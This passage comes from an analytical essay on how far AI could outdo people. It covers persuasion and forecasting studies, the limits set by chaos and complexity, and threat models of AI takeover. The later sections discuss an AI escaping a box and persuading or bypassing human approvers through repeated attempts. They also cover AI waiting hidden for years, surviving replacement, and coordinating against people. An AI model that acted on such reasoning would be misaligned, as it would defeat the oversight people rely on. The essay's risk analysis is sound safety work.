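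If these shifts simply add up, the uncoached debaters could match the AI by holding about 1.6 times as many conversations, and the canvassers 1.9 times as many. The AI's advantage is modest compared with a rook in chess. But the canvassers earned £140 an hour and an AI conversation probably costs pennies, so an AI with the same budget could reach far more people.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

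At the debaters' pace, writing 294 words takes almost nine minutes. Six debaters who shared the typing could produce that much in the time one of them takes to write an ordinary reply. The experiment did not include such teams, and it blocked copying and pasting, so debaters could not use prepared paragraphs. It is therefore strong evidence for the claim about one unaided person, but it does not show whether a well-organised group could match the AI.

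In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They gave 21 pence more on average after talking to an AI than after an unrelated chat. Talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by about 7 pence. The canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the estimate that the AI's effect was three times as large is approximate.

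In September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating to Save the Children.

The study is good evidence that it is possible to persuade strangers by text better than trained people do. It is weaker evidence against the exact prediction, because agreeing with a policy required no sacrifice and donors gave up at most £1. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power also still holds, because an AI can persuade only people who talk to it, and these participants were paid to do so. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages usually differ far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they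 are.

### Predicting events

Forecasters often measure their accuracy by the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. If an event really has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% will score 0.21 on average, and a forecast of 60% will score 0.22. Even the perfect forecast has a large error, so a much better mind could improve the second forecaster's score by only 0.01.

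Nobody knows the true probability of each event, so an average score of 0.22 could come from an excellent forecaster of uncertain events or a poor forecaster of predictable ones. The simplest way to show that people fall short of the best possible accuracy is to forecast the same events more accurately than they do.

In the summer of 2025, an AI system built by the company Mantic came eighth among several hundred entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. That October, the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, its test of AI forecasters. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in such tournaments, scored 0.081 and the best language model scored 0.101, where lower is better. From the trend in scores, the institute projected that models would catch up in late 2026. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* says AI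 may soon outperform the best superforecasters.

These scores are more than a year old, so they are a poor guide to the best current systems. They were compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which would fail only if AI beat teams of trained forecasters by a clear margin, not if it merely matched them.

How large an improvement in forecasting must be to matter depends on the subject. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes sport as designed to be hard to predict, with salary caps and drafts that keep teams evenly matched. Even a small improvement there may take a lot of skill. Armies also try to be unpredictable, so forecasting may be least useful against an intelligent opponent.

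### Small expeditions against large empires

Allies and new tactics mattered in some historical conflicts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, discussed three of them in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque took several ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, including Malacca in 1511 with about 1,200 men. Kokotajlo argues that modest advantages in technology and experience can let a small group defeat a much larger society, and that an AI might not need a large share of the world's resources to do the same.

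Historians object that this version of events leaves out most of the people who did the fighting. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), stresses the role of local allies, disease and steel weapons. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. He returned with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and at least tens of thousands of allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. By then, smallpox had killed a large part of the city's population, including the emperor Cuitláhuac. Pizarro arrived just after an Inca civil war, which had followed the death of an emperor, probably also from disease. Even so, the Spanish did not take the last independent Inca stronghold until 1572.

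Disease explains much less in Afonso's case, because people around the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to the same diseases as Europeans. These people also had guns, but the Portuguese had better warships and mostly seized ports they could supply by sea rather than whole countries. The Portuguese also failed at Aden in 1513.

Success stories like these can mislead us about how often such expeditions succeeded. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four of them reached safety. To estimate a small expedition's chances, we would have to count the failures too.

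Cortés's reliance on local allies weakens the claim that a few hundred people overpowered an empire, but the analogy still has some use. He arrived without a large army and gained one by using an existing conflict. An AI might do something similar with rival companies or states. However, the Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for fighting, and if they had stayed out of the war, Cortés's skill might not have saved him.

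Like the air conditioner example, the conquests are poor evidence about intelligence, because the Europeans' advantages were ships, steel, horses and knowledge of earlier conquests rather than greater intelligence.

### Equal resources at the start

Cortés's army grew during the war, so his resources in 1519 are a poor guide to what he had in 1521. Any claim about what an AI could do "with the same resources" as people has the same problem, because two sides that start with the same money and access can have very different amounts of each a year later.

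A better forecaster can turn a small advantage into money. Suppose a contract pays £1 if an event happens, its market price is 60 pence, and the true chance is 70%. Each contract brings an average profit of 10 pence, even though the better forecast improves the Brier score by only 0.01. To make their money grow as fast as possible over many such bets, a trader would stake a quarter of it each time. Starting with £1,000, the trader would typically have about £8,700 after 100 bets and £75,000 after 200. Someone who believed the market price would have no reason to bet and would still have £1,000.

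Real markets eventually stop this growth. Astral Codex Ten mentions someone whose AI had already taken all the easy money on Kalshi, a prediction market, and who was starting to face competition for the rest from people with similar systems. Greater skill is worth most before others have it too. Ord warns that if AI begins to improve itself quickly, the leading system could pull far ahead of a rival only a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

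Persuasion can gain an agent allies or donations, and skill at breaking into computers can gain it access that nobody granted. In Luuk's terms, both can increase the agent's control. These gains usually depend on other people's choices or mistakes. A bank can refuse to open an account, and a company can deny a program access to its passwords.

The human group can also invest and recruit, so its resources may grow too. A(agent, R, T) fixes only the resources each side starts with, so they may not stay equal. An AI might have little advantage if its resources stay fixed but a large one if it has a year to increase them.

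Restrictions on reinvesting can therefore matter more than the starting amount. If the trader could stake only £60 on each bet, they would make an average profit of £10 per bet. With the same forecasting skill, the original £1,000 would grow to about £3,000 after 200 bets, instead of £75,000.

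## Limits that bind any mind

An agent with unlimited money and equipment would still be unable to do some things, because nobody can do them. Genewein and colleagues state that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and list six kinds of limit:

| Limit | What it rules out, for example |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Sending a signal faster than light, or erasing information without using energy |
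| Real time | Learning how an experiment ends before it has run, unless a simulation is accurate enough |
| Physical manipulation | Building every conceivable arrangement of matter, or building anything instantly |
| Ignorance | Measuring, and so predicting and controlling, everything with perfect precision |
| Complexity | Solving every case of certain problems quickly and exactly |
| Logic | Having one method that answers every well-defined question |

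They add that it is hard to tell from the list whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. Comparing an AI with people also requires knowing how far each limit lies above what people can already do. Drug trials and other slow tests fall under the real-time limit. The other limits vary enormously in how far they exceed current human ability.

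### How far ahead anyone can predict

Many pinball tables have three round bumpers near the top. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) analyses a simplified version of this layout for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Three disks, each 2 cm in radius, stand 5 cm apart, and the aim is to keep the ball bouncing between them for as long as possible. Because the disks are round, a ball that hits slightly off target leaves at a slightly wrong angle and hits the next disk further off target. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5.

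This kind of growth is typical of *chaotic* systems. If an error starts at size δ and grows like e^(λt), it reaches a size Δ that spoils the prediction after a time

$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

This time is the *prediction horizon*. Because of the logarithm, measuring a million times more precisely always adds the same amount, 13.8/λ, however good the measurement was before. For the pinball, λ is about 1.6 per bounce, so a millionfold improvement adds 8.6 bounces:

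| Error at the start | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 1.9 |
| 0.1 mm | 3.3 |
| 0.001 mm | 6.2 |
| The width of an atom | 11.9 |

Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, because nobody can place the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. He bases this partly on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which a more exact position means a less exact velocity. That limit seems too strict for something as heavy as a pinball, since the principle alone would allow an 80-gram ball an error about ten million times smaller than an atom. But such precision would add only ten more bounces, and it would be extremely hard to achieve because the atoms in the ball and the disks are always jiggling.

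Weather is chaotic too. The forum post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* puts the limit for predicting it at two weeks. Forecasts are now useful for about ten days, so people can already predict the weather for most of that period.

More precise measurement helps even less with weather than the formula suggests. Errors in large weather systems take a day or two to double, but errors in a single cloud can double within an hour or so. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in 1969 that each further improvement in detail may therefore extend the forecast by less than the one before. If the first improvement added a week, the next half a week, and so on, the total gain would never exceed two weeks.

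The remaining few days could still give an AI an ability that people lack, such as reliably forecasting a storm 13 days ahead. Averages also remain predictable despite chaos. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

### Steering without predicting

Heninger writes that good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, rather than trying to calculate 12 bounces. He takes this as evidence that chaos limits skill. A commenter on the forum copy of *You can't predict a game of pinball* replies that control usually means avoiding chaotic situations. Both are right, but about different outcomes. It may be impossible to keep the ball between the disks for 20 bounces, but an expert can still get a very high score.

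An agent that can keep correcting a system also needs to predict much less. Suppose a player could nudge the ball after every bounce, with an error of 0.1 mm each time. The error would grow to only about 0.5 mm before the next nudge, so the player could keep the ball between the disks indefinitely by predicting one bounce at a time. The X-29's computers kept an unstable aircraft in the air in much the same way.

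Sometimes a controller can control a chaotic system without even observing it. A double pendulum, made of two rods hinged end to end, can swing chaotically, but *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that rapid vibration can force it into a predictable upright position.

Around 1950, the mathematician John von Neumann gave a lecture on predicting the weather. As the physicist Freeman Dyson later summarised it, von Neumann expected that people would be able to predict every stable process and control every unstable one. People have since become much better at predicting the weather, but they still can't control it. Controlling a system requires access to it at the right moments and enough force to change its course, and better understanding doesn't always provide either.

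AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI escapes from a box through a long chain of events. The AI says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in a later conversation, and the consequences eventually lead to factories that can kill everyone. Chaos makes such a plan absurd if the AI has to foresee the whole chain from inside the box. But AI Impacts notes that many people's views don't depend on this story. An AI that could keep talking to people could correct its plan as it went along, so the story is a poor guide to what that AI could do.

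### Answers that are not in the data

Some questions stay open no matter how much data of the same kind people collect. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, illustrate this with an election poll from May 2024. Fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded. Of those who did, 54.4% supported Donald Trump, but the poll did not record whom the people who did not respond supported.

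If a share *p* of people respond and a share *m* of those support a candidate, then the candidate's support among everyone lies between

$$mp \quad\text{and}\quad mp + (1-p)$$

The lower figure assumes that none of the people who didn't respond support the candidate, and the upper figure assumes that all of them do. For this poll, the range is 0.7% to 99.4%. The number of people contacted doesn't appear in the formula, so phoning a million more would not narrow the range if the same share responded. With a 90% response rate, the range would be 49% to 59%.

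Pollsters usually get a single figure by assuming that nonrespondents resemble respondents of the same age, sex and so on. Dominitz and Manski don't find this credible and prefer weaker assumptions, such as a maximum difference between the two groups. For example, if support among nonrespondents differs from the respondents' 54.4% by at most 5 points, the range becomes 49.5% to 59.3%, which is far narrower but still doesn't settle whether the candidate has a majority.

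The same problem arises in medicine, because nobody can observe how a patient who took one drug would have done on another. Assigning drugs at random lets researchers estimate the average difference in their effects, as long as patients take their assigned drug and stay in the trial, though often some don't.

Without further assumptions, people have already reached this limit, because the range follows from arithmetic and no mind could narrow it. A better mind might choose better assumptions, for instance by studying how people who don't answer polls voted in earlier elections. Dominitz and Manski doubt that current AI is on course to do this, because the published machine-learning methods they reviewed mostly fill in missing data using the same questionable assumption that pollsters make. They allow that a future AI might find an approach that people cannot now imagine.

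A simpler approach is to collect a different kind of data, such as follow-up interviews with people who didn't respond. Even AIXI, a theoretically ideal agent described by Genewein and colleagues, starts out ignorant and has to explore to get information. It achieves the best possible average result across all environments that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more, but no real computer can run it.

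### Problems that no method solves in every case

Other questions are hard even for someone with all the relevant information. Suppose a programmer claims to have a checker that can examine any program and tell whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Someone else could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. A question is *undecidable* if no program can answer it correctly in every case.

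This limit applies to people too, if a computer can in principle simulate a brain. Most scientists think it can, though the physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that consciousness may involve physics that no computer can reproduce. Many particular cases are still easy. For example, a program that tries a million lock codes in order will obviously stop after the last one. An AI could be far better than people at judging whether the programs that matter in practice will stop, even without a method that works for every program.

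A problem is *intractable* if it can be solved in principle but doing so takes far too long. In 3-SAT, the task is to find a set of yes-or-no choices that satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. Checking a proposed answer is quick, but every known method for finding one is very slow in the worst cases. Most computer scientists believe no quick method exists, though nobody has proved it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger conjecture that the number of steps must grow exponentially with the number of choices.

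That conjecture may be false. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that on 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof by an internal model. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* mentions a similar claim by Anthropic. OpenAI checked its proof in Lean. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker result that would still disprove the hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who formulated the hypothesis, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. They had not confirmed the proof when these reports appeared.

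A correct disproof would not make all such problems easy. For example, a method that takes 2 to the power √*n* steps would violate the hypothesis, but for 10,000 choices it would still need 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. NDTV notes that the result doesn't directly break existing encryption. The case is mainly a reason not to treat every believed limit as proven.

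### When an approximate answer is enough

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued that the difficulty of many real problems grows so quickly with their size that extra intelligence would gain little. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, replies that results showing this kind of difficulty usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of places, is intractable in that sense, yet researchers have found the shortest tour of 85,900 places. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest one, a difference that would hardly matter to a delivery company.

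People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates badly may do well once somebody paints lines on the floor.

Gwern's other main reply is that a small advantage can have large effects. Under the chess rating formula, the 2016 version of the program Komodo would score about 94% on average against the world champion Magnus Carlsen at his best. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. The argument is strongest for contests that someone has to win. A delivery company that shortens its routes by 1% saves money and may ruin its competitors, but it still delivers to the same addresses.

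Approximation also has limits. In 3-SAT, random guessing satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Unless a quick method can solve 3-SAT exactly, no quick method can guarantee a noticeably better result in every case, even when all the conditions can be met together. An approximately correct encryption key is useless. One commenter on *Complexity no bar to AI* calls complexity a "decent heuristic" for a problem's difficulty, especially when it measures typical cases and approximate answers. That seems reasonable, but such estimates have to be made separately for each problem and don't support a general ceiling on AI.

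### Light and energy

Most physical limits are far above what the human brain reaches. Nerve signals travel at around 100 metres a second at most, about three million times slower than light. But the speed of light could seriously constrain a much faster mind. A signal takes at least 67 milliseconds to travel along the Earth's surface to the opposite side. A mind running ten million times faster than a person, which is Bostrom's figure for how much faster electronics are than neurons, would experience that as nearly eight days. If its parts were spread around the world, they would work more like separate minds exchanging slow messages than like one brain.

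Computing also takes energy. By *Landauer's principle*, erasing one bit of information at room temperature uses at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at that limit is enough to erase 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. One rough estimate, which could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 or more, puts the brain's work at 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, even if each operation erased a thousand bits, the limit would allow about 7,000 times as much work for the same power. The principle applies only to erasing, so a computer that erased almost nothing could in theory use even less energy.

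### What the limits say about AI and people

These limits mean that even a superintelligence could not do everything. Some people go further and argue that because the world is full of chaos and intractable problems, an AI could not do much more than people can. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that people can't achieve much either. Defenders of the argument would have to show that people have already found nearly all the usable regularities, without also ruling out further human progress.

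Nobody has shown that people are close to the limits in general, and it probably isn't true. People are at the limit in noughts and crosses and fairly close to it in weather forecasting, but nowhere near it in how little energy computing uses. For most of what people care about, such as treating diseases or designing machines, nobody knows where the limit lies. Ord expects any runaway improvement in AI to level off eventually, but points out that it could level off many orders of magnitude above where it started.

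An agent can also get around a limit without breaking it. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so finding one by trial at a trillion guesses a second would typically take around 400 million times the age of the universe. A thief can avoid that search by reading the key off its owner's computer. Gwern lists methods that the US National Security Agency has used to defeat encryption, including intercepting computers in the mail to plant bugs in them.

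Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, thinks a superintelligence is more likely to find unexpected ways to make a limit's assumptions false than to break the limit itself. For example, no intelligence can directly break software that programmers have proved secure, but the proof assumes that the hardware works properly.

Such proofs are still useful because they leave defenders with less to protect. If the software itself cannot fail, defenders can concentrate on guarding the hardware and the people with access to it. How much safer this makes them depends on whether they have noticed every assumption in the proof, and a more capable attacker is more likely to find one they missed.

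## What arguments about AI catastrophe assume about speed, knowledge and time

An AI could stay well within all these limits and still be extremely dangerous. Writers who think AI could kill or permanently overpower everyone disagree about what advantage it would need. Some assume technology that people cannot foresee, while others assume only minds of roughly human ability that are very fast or very numerous. Some dangers require only access to harmful systems that already exist. Whether an AI would want to cause a catastrophe is a separate question.

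### Technology that people cannot foresee

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence. They expect it to develop more advanced technology than people have now. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the book's online supplement, they use living cells as a guide to what such technology might do. Kinesins, proteins that carry cargo inside cells, walk along their tracks at up to 200 steps a second. These proteins show that tiny machines are possible, but not how long it would take anyone to design new ones.

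Slow experiments are an obvious limit on what faster thinking can achieve. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that minds thinking a thousand times faster would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. But they expect such minds to find ways around the delay. For example, an AI might combine several tests and separate the results afterwards. It might also build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right, much as engineers planned for both results of the GPS clock test, though the device would fail if none of the guesses were right.

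Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which was expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and most of the mapping happened in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. This is good evidence that people can remove bottlenecks. But the project took 13 years because the better methods arrived late. A faster mind might have thought of them sooner, but people would still have had to build and test the machines.

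Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but not about how difficult it will be to develop specific technologies. It suggests picking one technology, such as self-replicating space probes, and setting assumptions about the number of AI workers, their speed and the equipment they control. A(agent, R, T) requires the same details. Without them, it is hard to say whether an AI would take a month or 30 years to develop a new technology.

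### Human-level minds in large numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on the risks of AI, thinks the danger does not depend on superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he imagines a system that can do anything a person working remotely could do. Training such a system takes far more computing than running one copy of it. The number of copies that its developer could run for a year on the computing power used for training is

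$$N = \frac{\text{computing used to train the system}}{\text{computing one copy uses in a year}}$$

Karnofsky estimates that there would be several hundred million copies of the AI. That is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers, increasing their number to billions.

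The estimate depends heavily on how much computing each copy needs. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run probably cost around $9 per agent per hour. At that price, running 300 million agents for a year would cost about $24 trillion, roughly a fifth of the world's annual output. If the price fell fourfold each year, running them for a year would cost about $6 billion after six years. This is only a rough check, because an agent is not equivalent to a person, but it suggests that Karnofsky's population is unaffordable today and might soon become affordable.

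MIRI's *The Problem* puts more weight on speed. Its minimum scenario is a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times normal speed. It claims they would make two hundred years of scientific progress every week. At that speed, a week does allow about 192 years of thinking, but MIRI concedes that testing would slow progress. If tests take up just 1% of ordinary research time and nobody can shorten them, research goes only about 99 times faster, and a week yields about two years of progress.

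That would still be a century of progress in a year. MIRI also expects a fast mind to shorten its tests. It compares software developers, who try several designs a day, with designers of space probes, who plan carefully because every test is expensive. Any test would seem slow to a very fast mind, so MIRI expects it to plan everything as carefully as the probe designers do. MIRI also thinks such a mind would prefer very small machines, because they can run experiments and build things much faster than large ones.

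People could switch off the computers that either group runs on. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AIs would first need property and computers that are safe from shutdown, and that they could get these with help from human allies. His case relies on the AIs' resources growing after the start, as Cortés's army did. It also relies on his stated assumption that AI systems worldwide coordinate against people.

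### Dangerous systems that already exist

If a weapon or a power grid can already cause a disaster, an AI that gains control of it doesn't have to invent anything. A person who gained the same control could cause the same disaster. Luuk points out that leaders of ordinary ability have caused enormous harm because they inherited a powerful state. An AI's advantage would be getting past the safeguards more quickly, or trying to get past more of them at once.

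In several incidents in 2026, AI agents got into computer systems they had no permission to use. Human intruders break into such systems too, so these incidents show only that AI agents have an advantage in speed and numbers at finding ways in.

The four versions of the argument make different assumptions:

| Argument | Advantage over people | Starting resources | Deadline | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
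| Yudkowsky and Soares | Technology that people do not foresee | Computers, and some way to get physical work done | Before people stop it or catch up | Humanity without equally capable AI |
| MIRI | Thinking 10,000 times faster, at the least | The same | No date, but soon after superintelligence arrives | Humanity without equally capable AI |
| Karnofsky | Hundreds of millions of workers | The computers that trained the first system | No fixed date, but before people can shut it down | All of humanity |
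| An existing dangerous system | Faster or wider search for access | Enough knowledge, and a route to the controls | Before the operators respond | The people who guard that system |

None of these arguments depends on the unlimited-time claim. Even if the technology is unforeseeable, the AI only has to use it before humans develop it. Being able to invent it a century later would not help people. The versions based on technology, speed or numbers depend on the group claim. The version about existing systems may not, because a skilled group of people might be able to do the same thing.

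### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

Luuk breaks the argument into a chain of conditions, which makes it easier to see where people disagree. He uses "fast" to mean anything from minutes to a couple of weeks.

1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It either has the knowledge it needs at the start or lacks some of it.
3. If it lacks some, it acquires the rest fast.
4. It quickly turns its knowledge into control over something that can cause a catastrophe.
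5. Knowledge and control together make it able to cause one.
6. It uses that ability fast.

Luuk describes three routes through the chain. On the first, a dangerous system already exists and the AI already knows enough to use it, so condition 3 doesn't matter and everything depends on how quickly the AI can gain control. On the second, which is purely digital, the AI can run its tests on computers, so it can both learn and gain control quickly. Luuk accepts this route as the main exception to his argument. On the third, the AI must invent new physical technology. Luuk thinks this route usually fails at condition 3 because the experiments take months or years.

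Yudkowsky and Soares dispute that conclusion because they expect a superintelligence to need fewer and quicker experiments. MIRI agrees, and also devotes much of its case to condition 6, arguing that developers don't know how to give a superintelligence the goals they intend. Karnofsky's argument doesn't require condition 1, because his AIs are only as capable as people, and it doesn't require the rest of the chain to be fast. Luuk himself disputes condition 4 wherever institutions guard critical systems well. Condition 5 is hard to dispute because it follows from his definition of competence.

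Luuk says the six conditions are enough for a fast catastrophe, but accepts that one could also happen slowly or by accident. The chance of a catastrophe could therefore be higher than the chance that all six hold, which would be less than 2% if each had an even chance given the ones before it. MIRI adds that an AI could prepare many approaches at the same time and would need only one to work. If 20 independent plans each had a 10% chance of success, there would be an 88% chance that at least one worked. The plans may not be independent, though, because a failed attempt would probably put people on guard against the rest.

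### Making an AI wait for approval

Luuk used his simulation of research to estimate how much mandatory approvals would slow an AI down. He required approval for ten of the 100 possible discoveries, choosing ones that many others depended on. A test that needed approval took 20 times as long as an ordinary one in the digital setting, and five times as long in the physical setting, where tests were already slow.

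| Setting | Time for the ordinary researcher | Time for the superintelligent researcher | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no approvals | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, no approvals | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Luuk concludes that approvals slow a superintelligent agent disproportionately. In the digital setting, they make the agent take almost five times as long, and an ordinary researcher only 1.6 times as long. But they add more time to the researcher's work, 56 units against 41 for the agent. The agent's speed advantage shrinks mainly because a similar delay makes a much bigger proportional difference to a short task time than to a long one. For anyone trying to stop an AI, the 51.5 units it needs with approvals matter more than its lead over an ordinary researcher.

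The extra 41 units correspond to roughly two approvals, each of which adds 19. The simulated agent puts them off until it has done the quicker tests, then has to wait for each one before doing anything else. A real agent could request both approvals at the start and do its other work in the meantime. If the approvals didn't depend on each other or on that work, it might finish in a little over 20 units.

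A bigger limitation is that the approvers in the simulation eventually approve every request, and the agent can never bypass them. The simulation therefore measures the delay caused by an approval rule that everyone obeys. Real approvers might do better by refusing a dangerous request, or worse if an AI deceived or bypassed them.

### Whether the safeguards would hold

Luuk considers the objection that an AI could talk people into giving it access. The persuasion experiments with debaters and canvassers make this more plausible, although the participants gave up very little. Luuk replies that a well-designed institution requires several people to approve a critical action and confirms their identities through separate channels, so persuading one of them isn't enough.

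This reply is right but incomplete. If an AI has a 10% chance of fooling each of three approvers, and they judge independently, it will fool all three on average once in a thousand attempts. But over a thousand attempts it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so the institution must also stop anyone who keeps trying. The AI's chance is higher still if the approvers trust one another or all read the same AI-written summary, because then they don't judge independently.

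Luuk also admits that companies have commercial reasons to remove approvals that slow them down. The software firm that He and colleagues studied is a mild example, because its staff reviewed a smaller share of changes as they used more AI.

Another objection is that people may already know enough to cause a catastrophe, so an AI would only have to put the pieces together. Luuk gives two replies. If existing knowledge is enough, the priority is to keep the AI from gaining control. If the knowledge is incomplete, unreliable or hard to put into words, the AI still has to experiment. The 2025 laboratory trial gives the second reply some support, because access to language models did not detectably help novices complete the work. But the first reply is a major concession, because if existing knowledge is enough, slow experiments don't protect anyone and safety depends entirely on the safeguards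 around dangerous systems.

Luuk also discusses the claim that every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligence would find. He replies that the AI would also need the information and access to exploit the flaw, and would have to act before defenders respond, all of which depends on the particular system. He seems right that the claim doesn't follow from superintelligence alone. But an argument for catastrophe requires a flaw in only one system, provided that system can do enough damage.

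Luuk's reply to people who would rather limit the AI's intelligence is less convincing. He argues that if AI improves fast, nobody could reduce a running system's intelligence in time, and that if it improves slowly, other safeguards also have time to work. But in his digital setting, replacing the superintelligent researcher with the ordinary one raises the time from 10.5 units to 90, while adding approvals raises it only to 51.5. He acknowledges that lower intelligence delays progress substantially in every setting.

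That doesn't answer MIRI, which wants governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Luuk's better reason for doubting that limits on intelligence would last is that a limited system is less useful, and another developer may build an unlimited one. MIRI agrees that cautious companies can't solve the problem by stopping on their own, so it calls for a worldwide ban.

### An AI that can wait

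Slow experiments keep an AI from causing a catastrophe within two weeks, but the AI may be willing to wait. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that a hostile AI might first spend years or decades gathering resources, knowledge and influence. The AIs Karnofsky describes also mostly behave well until they see a chance to win, like people planning a revolution. MIRI expects a superintelligence to make itself indispensable or undetectable before it acts.

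If approving each unit takes a day, approvals raise the superintelligent researcher's time in Luuk's physical setting from 2.7 years to 5.1. They would make a fast catastrophe even less likely, but would delay an AI that can wait by only 2.4 years. Luuk's chain doesn't cover such an AI, because it requires each step to be fast. His argument about experiments is therefore much stronger against a sudden takeover than against a slow one.

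However, an AI that waits risks being discovered. If people have a 20% chance each year of discovering its plan, it has a 33% chance of staying hidden for five years and about a 1% chance of staying hidden for 20. If the yearly chance is only 2%, it has a 67% chance of staying hidden for 20 years. Whether waiting is a good strategy therefore depends heavily on how closely people inspect the AI systems they use.

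Companies also replace their models with newer ones, so an AI that waits to act must either survive being replaced or ensure its successor shares its aims. MIRI itself notes that people could threaten a superintelligence by building a second one with different goals.

People can use the extra time too. They can do little about an unexpected threat in two weeks, but in ten years they could rebuild vulnerable software or learn what happens inside an AI. So an AI gains from waiting only if its position improves faster than theirs. Karnofsky thinks it would, because businesses would keep giving AI more work, possibly including control of robots and weapons.

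The essay *The Rational King* argues that if hiding is the best strategy, an AI that hid successfully would leave the world looking exactly as it does now. If so, the world's normal appearance is no evidence for or against such an AI. But even a well-hidden system has to use computers, electricity and money, which auditors can look for. Earlier, less capable systems would also probably hide less well, so people would have a chance to catch some attempts first. MIRI worries that people who see these attempts will conclude that the behaviour is harmless because the systems are still bad at it.

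### Defenders who have AI too

An AI's advantage over unaided people in speed or numbers would matter much less if people had equally capable AI on their side. A pilot can't approve each adjustment that an X-29's computers make, but an AI monitor might check another AI's actions as fast as they happen.

Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so no single system could overpower the rest. He replies that this doesn't help if AI systems share goals that differ from ours and are willing to work together. He thinks the relevant comparison is between the total number and resources of AIs and those of humans. But that comparison is right only if almost all the AIs are on the same side. If most of them work reliably for people, they should be counted on the human side.

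How likely AI systems are to take the same side probably depends on how they were made. Copies of one model have the same training and may have the same hidden aims, so using one copy to watch another is a weak safeguard. Models from different companies are likely to differ more, although companies often use similar data and methods. People can also use obedient AI against other people, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by humans as a danger alongside takeover by AI.

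Even loyal AI may not be enough if attacking is easier than defending. Suppose a critical system has 1,000 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in. If the defenders' AI has a 99% chance of fixing each flaw in time, about ten will remain. To have a 95% chance of fixing them all, it needs a 99.995% chance of fixing each one. But the attacker still has to find a remaining flaw, and defenders can arrange their systems so that a single flaw gives access to very little.

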